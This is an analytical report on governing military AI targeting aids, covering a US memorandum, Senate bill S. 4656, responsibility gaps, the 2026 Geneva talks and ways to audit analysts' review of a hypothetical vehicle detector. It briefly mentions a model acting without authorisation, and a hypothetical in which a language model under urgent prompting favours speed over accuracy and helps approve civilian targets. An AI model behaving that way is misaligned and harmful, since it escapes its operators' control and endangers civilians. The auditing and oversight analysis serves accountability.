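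The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of, disable, or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

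The memorandum's wording is narrower than that, referring to a repeated pattern of conduct and to a company's "capability" to prevent use. A remote off switch is clearly such a capability, but a written restriction that both sides agreed to might not be, since the government could still run the model and argue about the breach later. Officials who want to drop a supplier will probably prefer the broader reading.

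A staff officer could not learn from either side's preferred clause whether anyone has tested the model for the task at hand. A contract could address this separately from the argument over authority by requiring the supplier to list the tasks it has tested and the failures it knows about, and the government to name the official who approves use for any other task. This would not satisfy a company that objects to fully autonomous weapons however well they work, but it would get the supplier's knowledge to the people who need it.

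### What S. 4656 would require

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), a U.S. Senate bill, would put many of these duties into law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June 2026, three days before Trump's memorandum, and it went to the Committee on Armed Services.

The bill classifies applications by their use. Any application that supports lethal targeting decisions, including software that recommends targets, would count as "high-consequence". The Pentagon could deploy it only after an official at or above under secretary level, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had confirmed in writing that it met a list of requirements. These rules differ greatly from the present directive.

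| System | Directive 3000.09 | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| The invented detector | Exempt | Needs approval by a senior official |
| A drone with target lock | Normally no senior review | Allowed if the defence secretary certifies it |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles | Normally no senior review | Allowed with approval and certification |
| A drone that picks its own target in an area | Two approvals by three officials | Banned unless Congress approves that system |

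For a weapon in the last row, the Pentagon would have to explain to Congress why a weapon with more human control could not do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. The bill would also ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons or carrying out their launch.

Its exceptions for defence are narrow. A supervised system could protect a base "with personnel" or a crewed platform, so an automated gun at an unstaffed radar station might not qualify. An army facing hundreds of drones a night would have good reason to ask for a wider exception.

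Many of the requirements resemble the fields of a role specification. The Pentagon would have to document the intended environment and known limitations, train operators to override the system, and prepare a fallback and a log. It would also have to identify an accountable person with the "authority and practical ability" to stop the system. An analyst with a reject button but no time to use it would lack that practical ability.

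However, the bill sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. It also allows a "chain of decision-makers" instead of one person, and a chain can include six people who each know a different part of the problem. The bill requires the Pentagon to record where it intends to use a detector, but does not clearly require a new approval when an approved detector moves from farmland to a city.

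Suppliers of the most capable models would have to report serious incidents, such as theft of a model or tampering with its training data, within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report some other problems, including a model that has acted without authorisation. The reports would go to several Pentagon offices, the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. The units using the model are not among the listed recipients, although they would have the most urgent need to know.

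### The responsibility gap

These rules assume that someone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning system does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in 2004. We usually hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because they control it and can predict what it will do. He argued that when a machine changes its behaviour by learning, neither can predict it well enough to deserve the blame for the harm it causes, which leaves a responsibility gap.

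In 2007, Robert Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they could not foresee its later choices. The commander gave the order, but the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

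The argument is strongest for a machine whose behaviour is entirely unpredictable, which present systems are not. Nobody could say in advance which of the detector's 135 boxes on the invented road would be wrong, but the tests gave an estimate of about 45. People are regularly held responsible for taking a known risk even when they could not foresee the particular accident, as when a driver speeds past a school and hits a child. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than Sparrow suggests when the tests match the conditions of use, and it grows as the two diverge.

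The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. She drew on cases such as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Case histories show that this can happen but not how often.

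The analyst in the city, who has some 20 seconds for each box, could easily take the blame for a mistake. If one accepted box leads to a strike on a bakery van, the log contains the analyst's name and the time of the click, but it may not contain the name of whoever moved the detector without new tests. An inquiry could then punish the analyst without questioning the people who created the workload. One strike could therefore lead to both Matthias's responsibility gap and Elish's moral crumple zone.

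### Command responsibility, tested in snow

Militaries usually say that commanders are responsible for what happens under their command. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon told Bloomberg its AI leaves commanders "in charge of every decision". Under the more exact doctrine in the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

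The doctrine of command responsibility does not transfer directly to machines, because it concerns crimes by subordinates and a detector cannot commit a crime. Its test of what a commander should have known is still useful, and commanders have their own duty to take feasible precautions before an attack. If the brigade uses the detector in snow, the analyst accepts a box round an ambulance, and a strike destroys the ambulance, fault depends on what the people involved knew.

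Responsibility is clearest when the commander had the list of permitted conditions, snow was not on it, and the brigade kept using the boxes in snow. The commander could see the snow without understanding the model, so there is no responsibility gap. The commander plainly broke the conditions of approval, but whether this amounts to a crime depends on how reckless the decision was.

It would be less fair to blame a commander who never received the list and was told only that the detector finds 90% of military vehicles. The main fault then lies with whoever approved the detector without making sure that information about its limits reached the brigade. The commander may share the blame for not asking, but a duty to ask is reasonable only if somebody has taught commanders which questions matter.

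Suppose an official had approved use in snow after the system made no errors in the 60 test passes over marked ambulances, and everyone in the brigade had followed the rules. The official should still have to defend accepting evidence that could not rule out an error on one pass in twenty, even if no law was broken. Recording that error rate next to the official's signature makes it possible to require this defence, and may also lead the official to ask for more test passes.

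In the hardest case, a relief agency has just borrowed army lorries, nobody on the brigade's side has heard about it, and the detector marks one as an army lorry, which is what it looks like. Perhaps no individual is at fault for the resulting strike. This is a real gap in responsibility, but machine learning did not create it, because a human observer could have made the same mistake. A government can still compensate the victims without finding anyone guilty. The gap also closes quickly if people report the strike, because the commander then knows about the lorries and has to act on that knowledge.

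Command responsibility works well when the commander has a written limit that specifies what to watch for, but poorly when the evidence stayed with the developer or tester. The same standard protects the analyst, who can fairly be blamed for accepting the box without looking only if they had a clear picture, a full minute and the freedom to refuse.

Creating a new command could make it unclear for a while who is responsible for which decision. Vincent quotes a memo in which Project Agincourt's leaders wrote that, if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Any such delegation should state whether responsibility for approving a new use moves with control of the drones.

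### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed international rules on the same questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's latest review conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November 2026.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to turn these elements into a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama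 formally proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

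Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. According to ABC News, leading developers of such weapons, including Russia and the United States, resist binding rules because they want more freedom to act. Since 2023, the United States has instead promoted a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy.

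The UN human rights office supports binding rules because it doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and because it worries about accountability and about armed groups getting autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on weapons that target people would be fairly easy to apply, because it depends on what the weapon is designed to attack. The ban on unpredictable weapons would have to specify the conditions of use as well as the weapon, because predictability depends on where the weapon is used. For example, the hypothetical tank-hunting weapon might be predictable in an empty training area and unpredictable among farm machinery.

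The experts' 2023 report gives some idea of what their phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" could mean in practice. It lists limits on target types and on an operation's duration, area and scale, and it includes training and instructions for operators. People set most of these limits before launch, and a state could follow them without having anyone approve each attack. A stricter version would need to specify when advance limits are enough, for example by tying a weapon's permitted time and area to the conditions in which testers have measured its errors.

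States that do not want to wait until 2028 could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions completed their treaties this way after talks inside the convention stalled. In October, a call for negotiations won the backing of 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto. A treaty made outside the convention would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out.

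## Auditing whether the human role works

Rules on human control, whether in a treaty or a state's own policy, achieve little unless people follow them and catch errors as a result. An auditor therefore has to find out whether anyone specified the human role, whether people followed the specification, and whether their work changed any outcomes. A brigade can write a good specification, follow it exactly, and still strike the same vehicles it would have struck without an analyst.

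### The records an audit needs

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that future tests of human oversight will range from simple checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the hypothetical vehicle detector has a role specification. To learn whether analysts notice wrong boxes and override them correctly, the auditor has to watch them work on cases with known answers. That takes longer and requires people who know how to run such studies, so an army may be tempted to stop at the checklist.

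| Audit question | Records needed | Invented example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody specify the role? | The signed specification, with the model version, data version and settings it covers | The specification covers version 3, and the brigade runs version 4 |
| Did people follow it? | For each box: model and data version, setting, information shown, time spent, decision and reason | Analysts accepted boxes with snow on the ground |
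| Did it change outcomes? | The same records, what the officer did next, and what the vehicle turned out to be | One analyst rejected a van, and another accepted it an hour later |

The van in the last row is an example of a likely failure, because the detector may box the same civilian vehicle every time the drone passes. If the analyst reviewing each pass has an independent 60% chance of rejecting the box, there is a 78% chance that at least one analyst accepts it in three passes. A log organised by box would still show a catch rate of about 60%. The log should link all the boxes around one vehicle, and a second analyst should be able to see an earlier rejection.

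*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control but weaken it in practice. One check it suggests is whether, in past cases, reviewers could actually change outcomes. For the detector, this means checking whether withdrawn boxes reached the officer before the strike.

The detector's specification lets the analyst reject a box without giving a reason. This protects the analyst's freedom to refuse but gives an auditor less information about refusals. The army could ask for a reason only when the analyst accepts a box, for example by having them mark the gun or the tracks that show the vehicle is military. The software could also record the analyst's judgement before the box appears, to show how often the box changes the analyst's mind. Adam and colleagues recommend this for clinicians,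 and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends it for people reviewing the work of AI that writes and tests software.

The records also have to cover what never reached the analyst. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that human oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends to reviewers. Its experiment tested one model on one task and did not observe any reviewers, but the argument applies to the detector, which leaves 865 of the road's 1,000 vehicles unmarked. The log needs to include the confidence threshold in force and a random sample of the unmarked video, because feedback on the boxes alone cannot reveal missed vehicles.

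### Why rejection rates mislead

The easiest figure to take from a log is the share of nominations that analysts reject. If *e* is again the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of wrongful rejections, the rejection rate is

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose that in one brigade a third of the boxes are wrong, and the analysts catch 20% of these and wrongly reject 5% of the correct ones. In another brigade only 5% of the boxes are wrong, and the analysts catch all of these and wrongly reject 5.3% of the correct ones. Both brigades reject 10% of all boxes, but by the earlier formula for errors after review, 30% of the first brigade's approvals are wrong and none of the second's are.

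The rejection rate is more useful if testers have measured *e* in the same conditions. Analysts cannot catch more wrong boxes than they reject, so *c* can be at most *r*/*e*. If a third of the boxes are wrong and analysts reject 10%, they catch at most 30% of the errors. A low rejection rate can therefore show that review is weak, but a high one cannot show that it is good, because analysts may be rejecting correct boxes.

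*Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly argues that operators who never override a machine with a measured error rate above zero are not really reviewing its decisions. This is right over thousands of decisions but not over a few. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer would find nothing to override in about three out of four sets of 30 decisions.

The rejection rate can also change when the analysts' performance has not. Analysts who catch 60% of errors and reject 5% of correct boxes would reject 23% of boxes on the road where one vehicle in ten is military, and 45% on the road where one in fifty is. A commander who saw that increase might praise the analysts for becoming more careful, although only the traffic had changed. Setting a target for rejections would be worse, because analysts could meet it by rejecting boxes at random.

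### Planted errors

An auditor can measure *c* directly by planting errors in an exercise. Testers mix nominations they know to be wrong into the queue, along with others they know to be right, and count what the analysts reject. Suppose analysts reject 28 of 40 planted wrong boxes, a catch rate of 70%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, contains every true rate *c* that satisfies

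|0.70 − *c*| ≤ 1.96 √(*c*(1 − *c*)/40)

This gives an interval of about 55 to 82% for the share of planted errors that analysts catch. If a third of the detector's boxes are wrong and analysts reject 5% of the correct ones, between 9% and 19% of the boxes they approve would be wrong. With 160 planted errors and the same observed catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 62 to 77%.

Forty errors are far too few to rank individual analysts. If eight analysts each see five of them, and each would catch 70% in the long run, there is still about a 76% chance that at least one catches two or fewer and looks incompetent. If the analysts differ in skill, or one exhausted shift handled half the errors, the 40 decisions are not independent and the interval understates the uncertainty.

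The result also depends on which errors the testers choose. Suppose analysts rejected 19 of the 20 planted boxes around haystacks but only nine of the 20 around farmers' pickups. The catch rate for pickups is 45%, which lies outside the interval. On a road where nearly all the wrong boxes are around pickups, the army should use 45%. Testers can avoid this problem by planting errors that the detector has actually made, in about the same proportions.

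Airports already test baggage screeners during normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that projects stored pictures of bombs, guns and knives onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require the software, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. But the pictures sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective.

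Analysts may recognise planted errors too. If they recognised 10 of the 40 as fakes and rejected them for that reason, they caught only 18 of the other 30, or 60%. Testers can reduce the risk by using real footage and asking analysts afterwards which boxes they suspected.

An army should be more cautious than an airport about planting errors in live operations, because an analyst who accepts a planted box could start a real strike. The software would have to remove every planted box before it reached the officer, and a fault in that step could kill people. Exercises are safer, but nobody in them is afraid of dying, and analysts who know that auditors are watching may take more care. The army should therefore assume that exercise results are probably optimistic. There is little research for estimating how much results would differ in live operations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in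 practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their real work.

### Monitoring between exercises

Since exercises are rare, somebody has to watch for changes between them. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of monitoring for machine learning systems. They point out that some changes in the data do no harm and some failures cause no visible change. In their example, a company uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and visits from young users suddenly drop. An engineer cannot tell from the drop alone whether to wait because the company has aimed its advertising at older people, retrain the model because a competitor is holding a sale, or repair the data because a fault has corrupted it.

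If the hypothetical detector's boxes fall from 45 an hour to 20, the enemy may have left or put its vehicles under netting, or the lens may be dirty. To find out which, headquarters needs reconnaissance reports from other sources and the drone's maintenance log. Adding more automatic alarms would not help much. If ten measures are checked every hour and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, headquarters gets about 12 false alarms a day and will soon ignore them.

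Leest and colleagues also report that engineers often record their monitoring rules only in chat messages or personal notes. In an army, where people change posts regularly, a unit would lose these rules when the person who wrote them left.

Individual analysts can't easily notice patterns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) addresses this by dividing oversight into three layers, using software that evaluates job applicants as an example. If the software transcribes an applicant's speech badly, the person handling the application can ignore its evaluation. Someone who monitors the whole system can stop the evaluations and warn the others, and compliance staff can propose a fix. In the brigade, an analyst can reject one box, but only somebody who sees every shift's records can notice that most of the wrong boxes come from one market town.

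That person cannot recheck every decision. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) treats the choice of which ones to check as a mathematical problem. An AI system makes decisions one after another, and a rule picks some of them for audit, for example by using the system's stated confidence. The aim is to audit as few as possible while keeping

expected unaudited errors / expected total errors ≤ *α*

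apart from a small excess that vanishes as the number of decisions grows. The approach allows for errors that change over time, even if an adversary causes them, which makes it attractive for war. However, an error no longer counts as escaped once somebody audits it, whether or not the auditor recognises it. If *α* is 10% and auditors recognise only 70% of the errors they see, 37% of all errors remain.

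Monitoring also depends on people reporting incidents, including near misses, such as when an analyst accepts a box round an ambulance and withdraws it a minute later. A month without reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that analysts fear the consequences of reporting. Rechecking a random sample of accepted boxes would help to show which. If a second analyst finds 15 wrongly accepted boxes that nobody reported, the reporting system has failed.

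### New assessments after an update or a move

Some events should lead to a new assessment even if monitoring has found nothing wrong. For the invented detector, the list might look like this.

| Event | Technical assessment | Legal assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat the stored tests and the planted-error exercise | Do the limits still suit the new error rates? |
| Move to another area | Run local trials, with local ambulances | Did the reviewer consider these targets and civilians? |
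| New rules of engagement | Find labels that depend on the old rules | Does the analyst's question still fit the rules? |
| Several similar error reports | Search the log for a common cause | Should use stop until somebody finds the cause? |
| 30 days without any of these | Recheck a random sample | Does the approval still rest on correct facts? |

The planted-error exercise belongs in the first row because an update can change which errors the analysts have to catch. Suppose 20 of the detector's 45 wrong boxes are drawn around haystacks and 25 around pickups. If analysts catch 95% of the haystack errors and 45% of the pickup errors, as in the exercise, they wrongly accept about 15 boxes. An update then removes all 20 haystack errors, cutting the detector's wrong boxes by 44%. The analysts still accept about 14 wrong boxes, because they were already rejecting nearly all the haystacks. An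 engineer who tested only the detector would greatly overestimate the benefit of the update.

Pentagon policy is weak on repeated testing with users. A 2025 GAO comparison found that policies for the purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely left out the practices of leading companies, according to MeriTalk. The policies for software and urgent purchases did somewhat better. The Navy rejected a recommendation to formally include continuing user input in test plans, arguing that its programmes already have to work with fleet operators.

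### The Asser Institute's proposal

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), published by the Asser Institute, an international law research centre in The Hague, proposes reassessing military AI throughout its use. It starts with two hypothetical failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misclassifies people in traditional clothing when a certain pattern appears at a certain angle. Testers had included regional clothing but not that angle. In the second, officers under pressure phrase their questions to a language model urgently, which leads it to favour speed over accuracy when helping them analyse targets. After a month, a non-governmental organisation's report reveals that many of the approved targets were civilians.

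Kwik argues that most rules on repeated reviews would miss both cases because they apply only when a system or its surroundings change. The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons, which requires a new review if the algorithms, environment or targets differ substantially, has this gap. The drones' software had contained the fault from the start, and only people's knowledge of it changed. Kwik proposes that new knowledge be enough to reopen an approval.

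Kwik calls the first part of his proposal iterative review. Reviewers treat every approval as provisional and keep reviewing the system after it enters service. They collect data from its use without waiting for complaints, and can change the approval immediately. In the drone case, they might ban the drones from regions where people wear such patterns. Kwik concedes that this would probably take longer than the month in which the civilians died. He therefore also wants units to act on their own, which he calls iterative assessment in deployment.

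Units can spot recurring errors only if they share reports with each other as well as with headquarters. A platoon commander who hears of one misidentified civilian may reasonably think it was an accident, but the pattern is hard to miss if twelve platoons in the same region each report one. Kwik also suggests that systems should log every input and output, much as flight recorders do on airliners, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

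Field reports would probably show that the drones misidentified local civilians but not that a textile pattern was the cause. Kwik thinks a commander could then reasonably stop using the drones, use them only after surveillance has found no local civilians in the area, or keep them for defence in places without local civilians. It would be unreasonable to check only that nobody in view wears distinctive clothing, because that relies on an untested guess about the cause. His general rule is to act on the broadest plausible explanation until somebody finds a narrower one. He would suspend the language model at once. Even if engineers discovered that urgent wording affected it, he would keep it out of use until they had tested its response to other emotions, such as anger.

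This rule is sensible, but the information needed to apply it is often missing. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that US assessments after strikes are often slow and incomplete. The assessments mostly focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim and rarely cover harm to civilians. Kwik also acknowledges that tracking civilian harm takes staff and surveillance aircraft away from other operations.

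The proposal also gives armed forces a reason not to collect reports. Kwik argues that nobody can call a commander's inaction unreasonable until reports have made the risk foreseeable, so a force that collects none would protect its commanders from blame. He assumes that armed forces act in good faith, and he presents his framework as good practice, not as existing law. To remove this incentive, a state could make collecting reports a duty in its own right and name an officer to answer for missing ones.

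### What GAO found in ten projects

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out the policy's six tenets, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction, KJZZ reports.

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the four largest services, and asked each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025 and that the project summaries were current as of March 2026. The auditors also used documents and statements from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the policy.

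| GAO's finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects with no requirements aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Respondents who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor outputs after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Respondents whose offices had identified operational risks | 6 of 10 |
| Components that had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 of 10 |
| Components that had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 of 10 |
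| Unfinished actions in the department's 2022 plan, as of April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Filled posts in the Responsible AI Division, as of February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

The other seven respondents said that continuous monitoring would take place. Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, which makes "don't know" a less damning answer than "no". The answer is still worrying because engineers have to build logging into a system before it enters service, and an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the outputs is unlikely to have asked for logging.

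The survey cannot show how common these problems are among the Pentagon's 378 reported AI uses, and GAO cautions against generalising from it. Even if the auditors had picked the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The answers were also officials' own accounts, mostly of plans and guidance, so they are evidence about whether the department has specified oversight but cannot establish whether any analyst rejects wrong nominations.

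The figures for unfinished actions and unfilled posts avoid this sampling problem because they cover the whole plan and division. But they measure effort, and a division with ten staff could still oversee poor reviews. The department's main working group on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times, officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

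GAO recommended a charter for the working group and action on the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short to judge. Officials also said they are unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, which is a more serious sign. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that two earlier recommendations also remain open, one to define which organisations handle which AI duties and the other to assign an owner and a timeline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce.

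### Who can audit during a war

Auditors need access to secret logs and independence from the people whose work they judge, and few organisations have both. A brigade's own staff can audit fastest, but they would be judging their own commander's work. The Pentagon's operational test office is independent of the services but has lost about half its civilian posts.

The Pentagon's own inspector general published a partly redacted evaluation of how the department governs and buys AI. In that report, a recommendation is "resolved" when managers have agreed to act or proposed a remedy, and "closed" only when the inspectors have verified the correction. By that standard, the GAO recommendations that the Pentagon agreed with in October are resolved but not closed.

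GAO answers to Congress and so is more independent, but in this review it relied heavily on what officials chose to report. Limited technical access is another obstacle. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps told GAO that tools for responsible AI were not available in its classified environment. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An auditor facing these limits could still plant errors and measure what analysts catch, but could not easily find out why the model makes mistakes.

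The Pentagon could require access in its contracts, as long as it keeps a record of which clauses worked. GAO, in a separate report on AI purchases, lists the department among four agencies that were not prepared to share lessons through a common website because their policies did not require them to collect any. Those lessons could have included contract terms on data rights and testing.

Journalists and aid organisations outside government may learn whom a strike killed, but they cannot see what was on the analyst's screen. An auditor with a security clearance could match their lists of strikes with the military's log. The auditor could publish how many reviews took place and how many systems passed, but give the detailed conditions only to Congress and the units that use the systems, so that an enemy doesn't learn where a system fails.

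Many outcomes would remain unknown even then. Suppose the invented brigade's analysts accept 100 boxes that lead to strikes, and investigators find out what 40 of the strikes hit: 36 military vehicles and four civilian ones. The error rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 4% to 64%, depending on what the other 60 hit. The rate among the 40 is 10%, but those strikes are probably not typical, because investigators can reach some places more easily than others and some strikes attract more attention.

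The auditor can reduce this bias by choosing strikes at random, before anyone knows how they turned out, and spending most of the investigators' time on those. Some wrecks will be behind enemy lines, where nobody can inspect them. The audit should count these as unknown, because counting them as correct would make a brigade appear most accurate in the areas where it can inspect the fewest wrecks.
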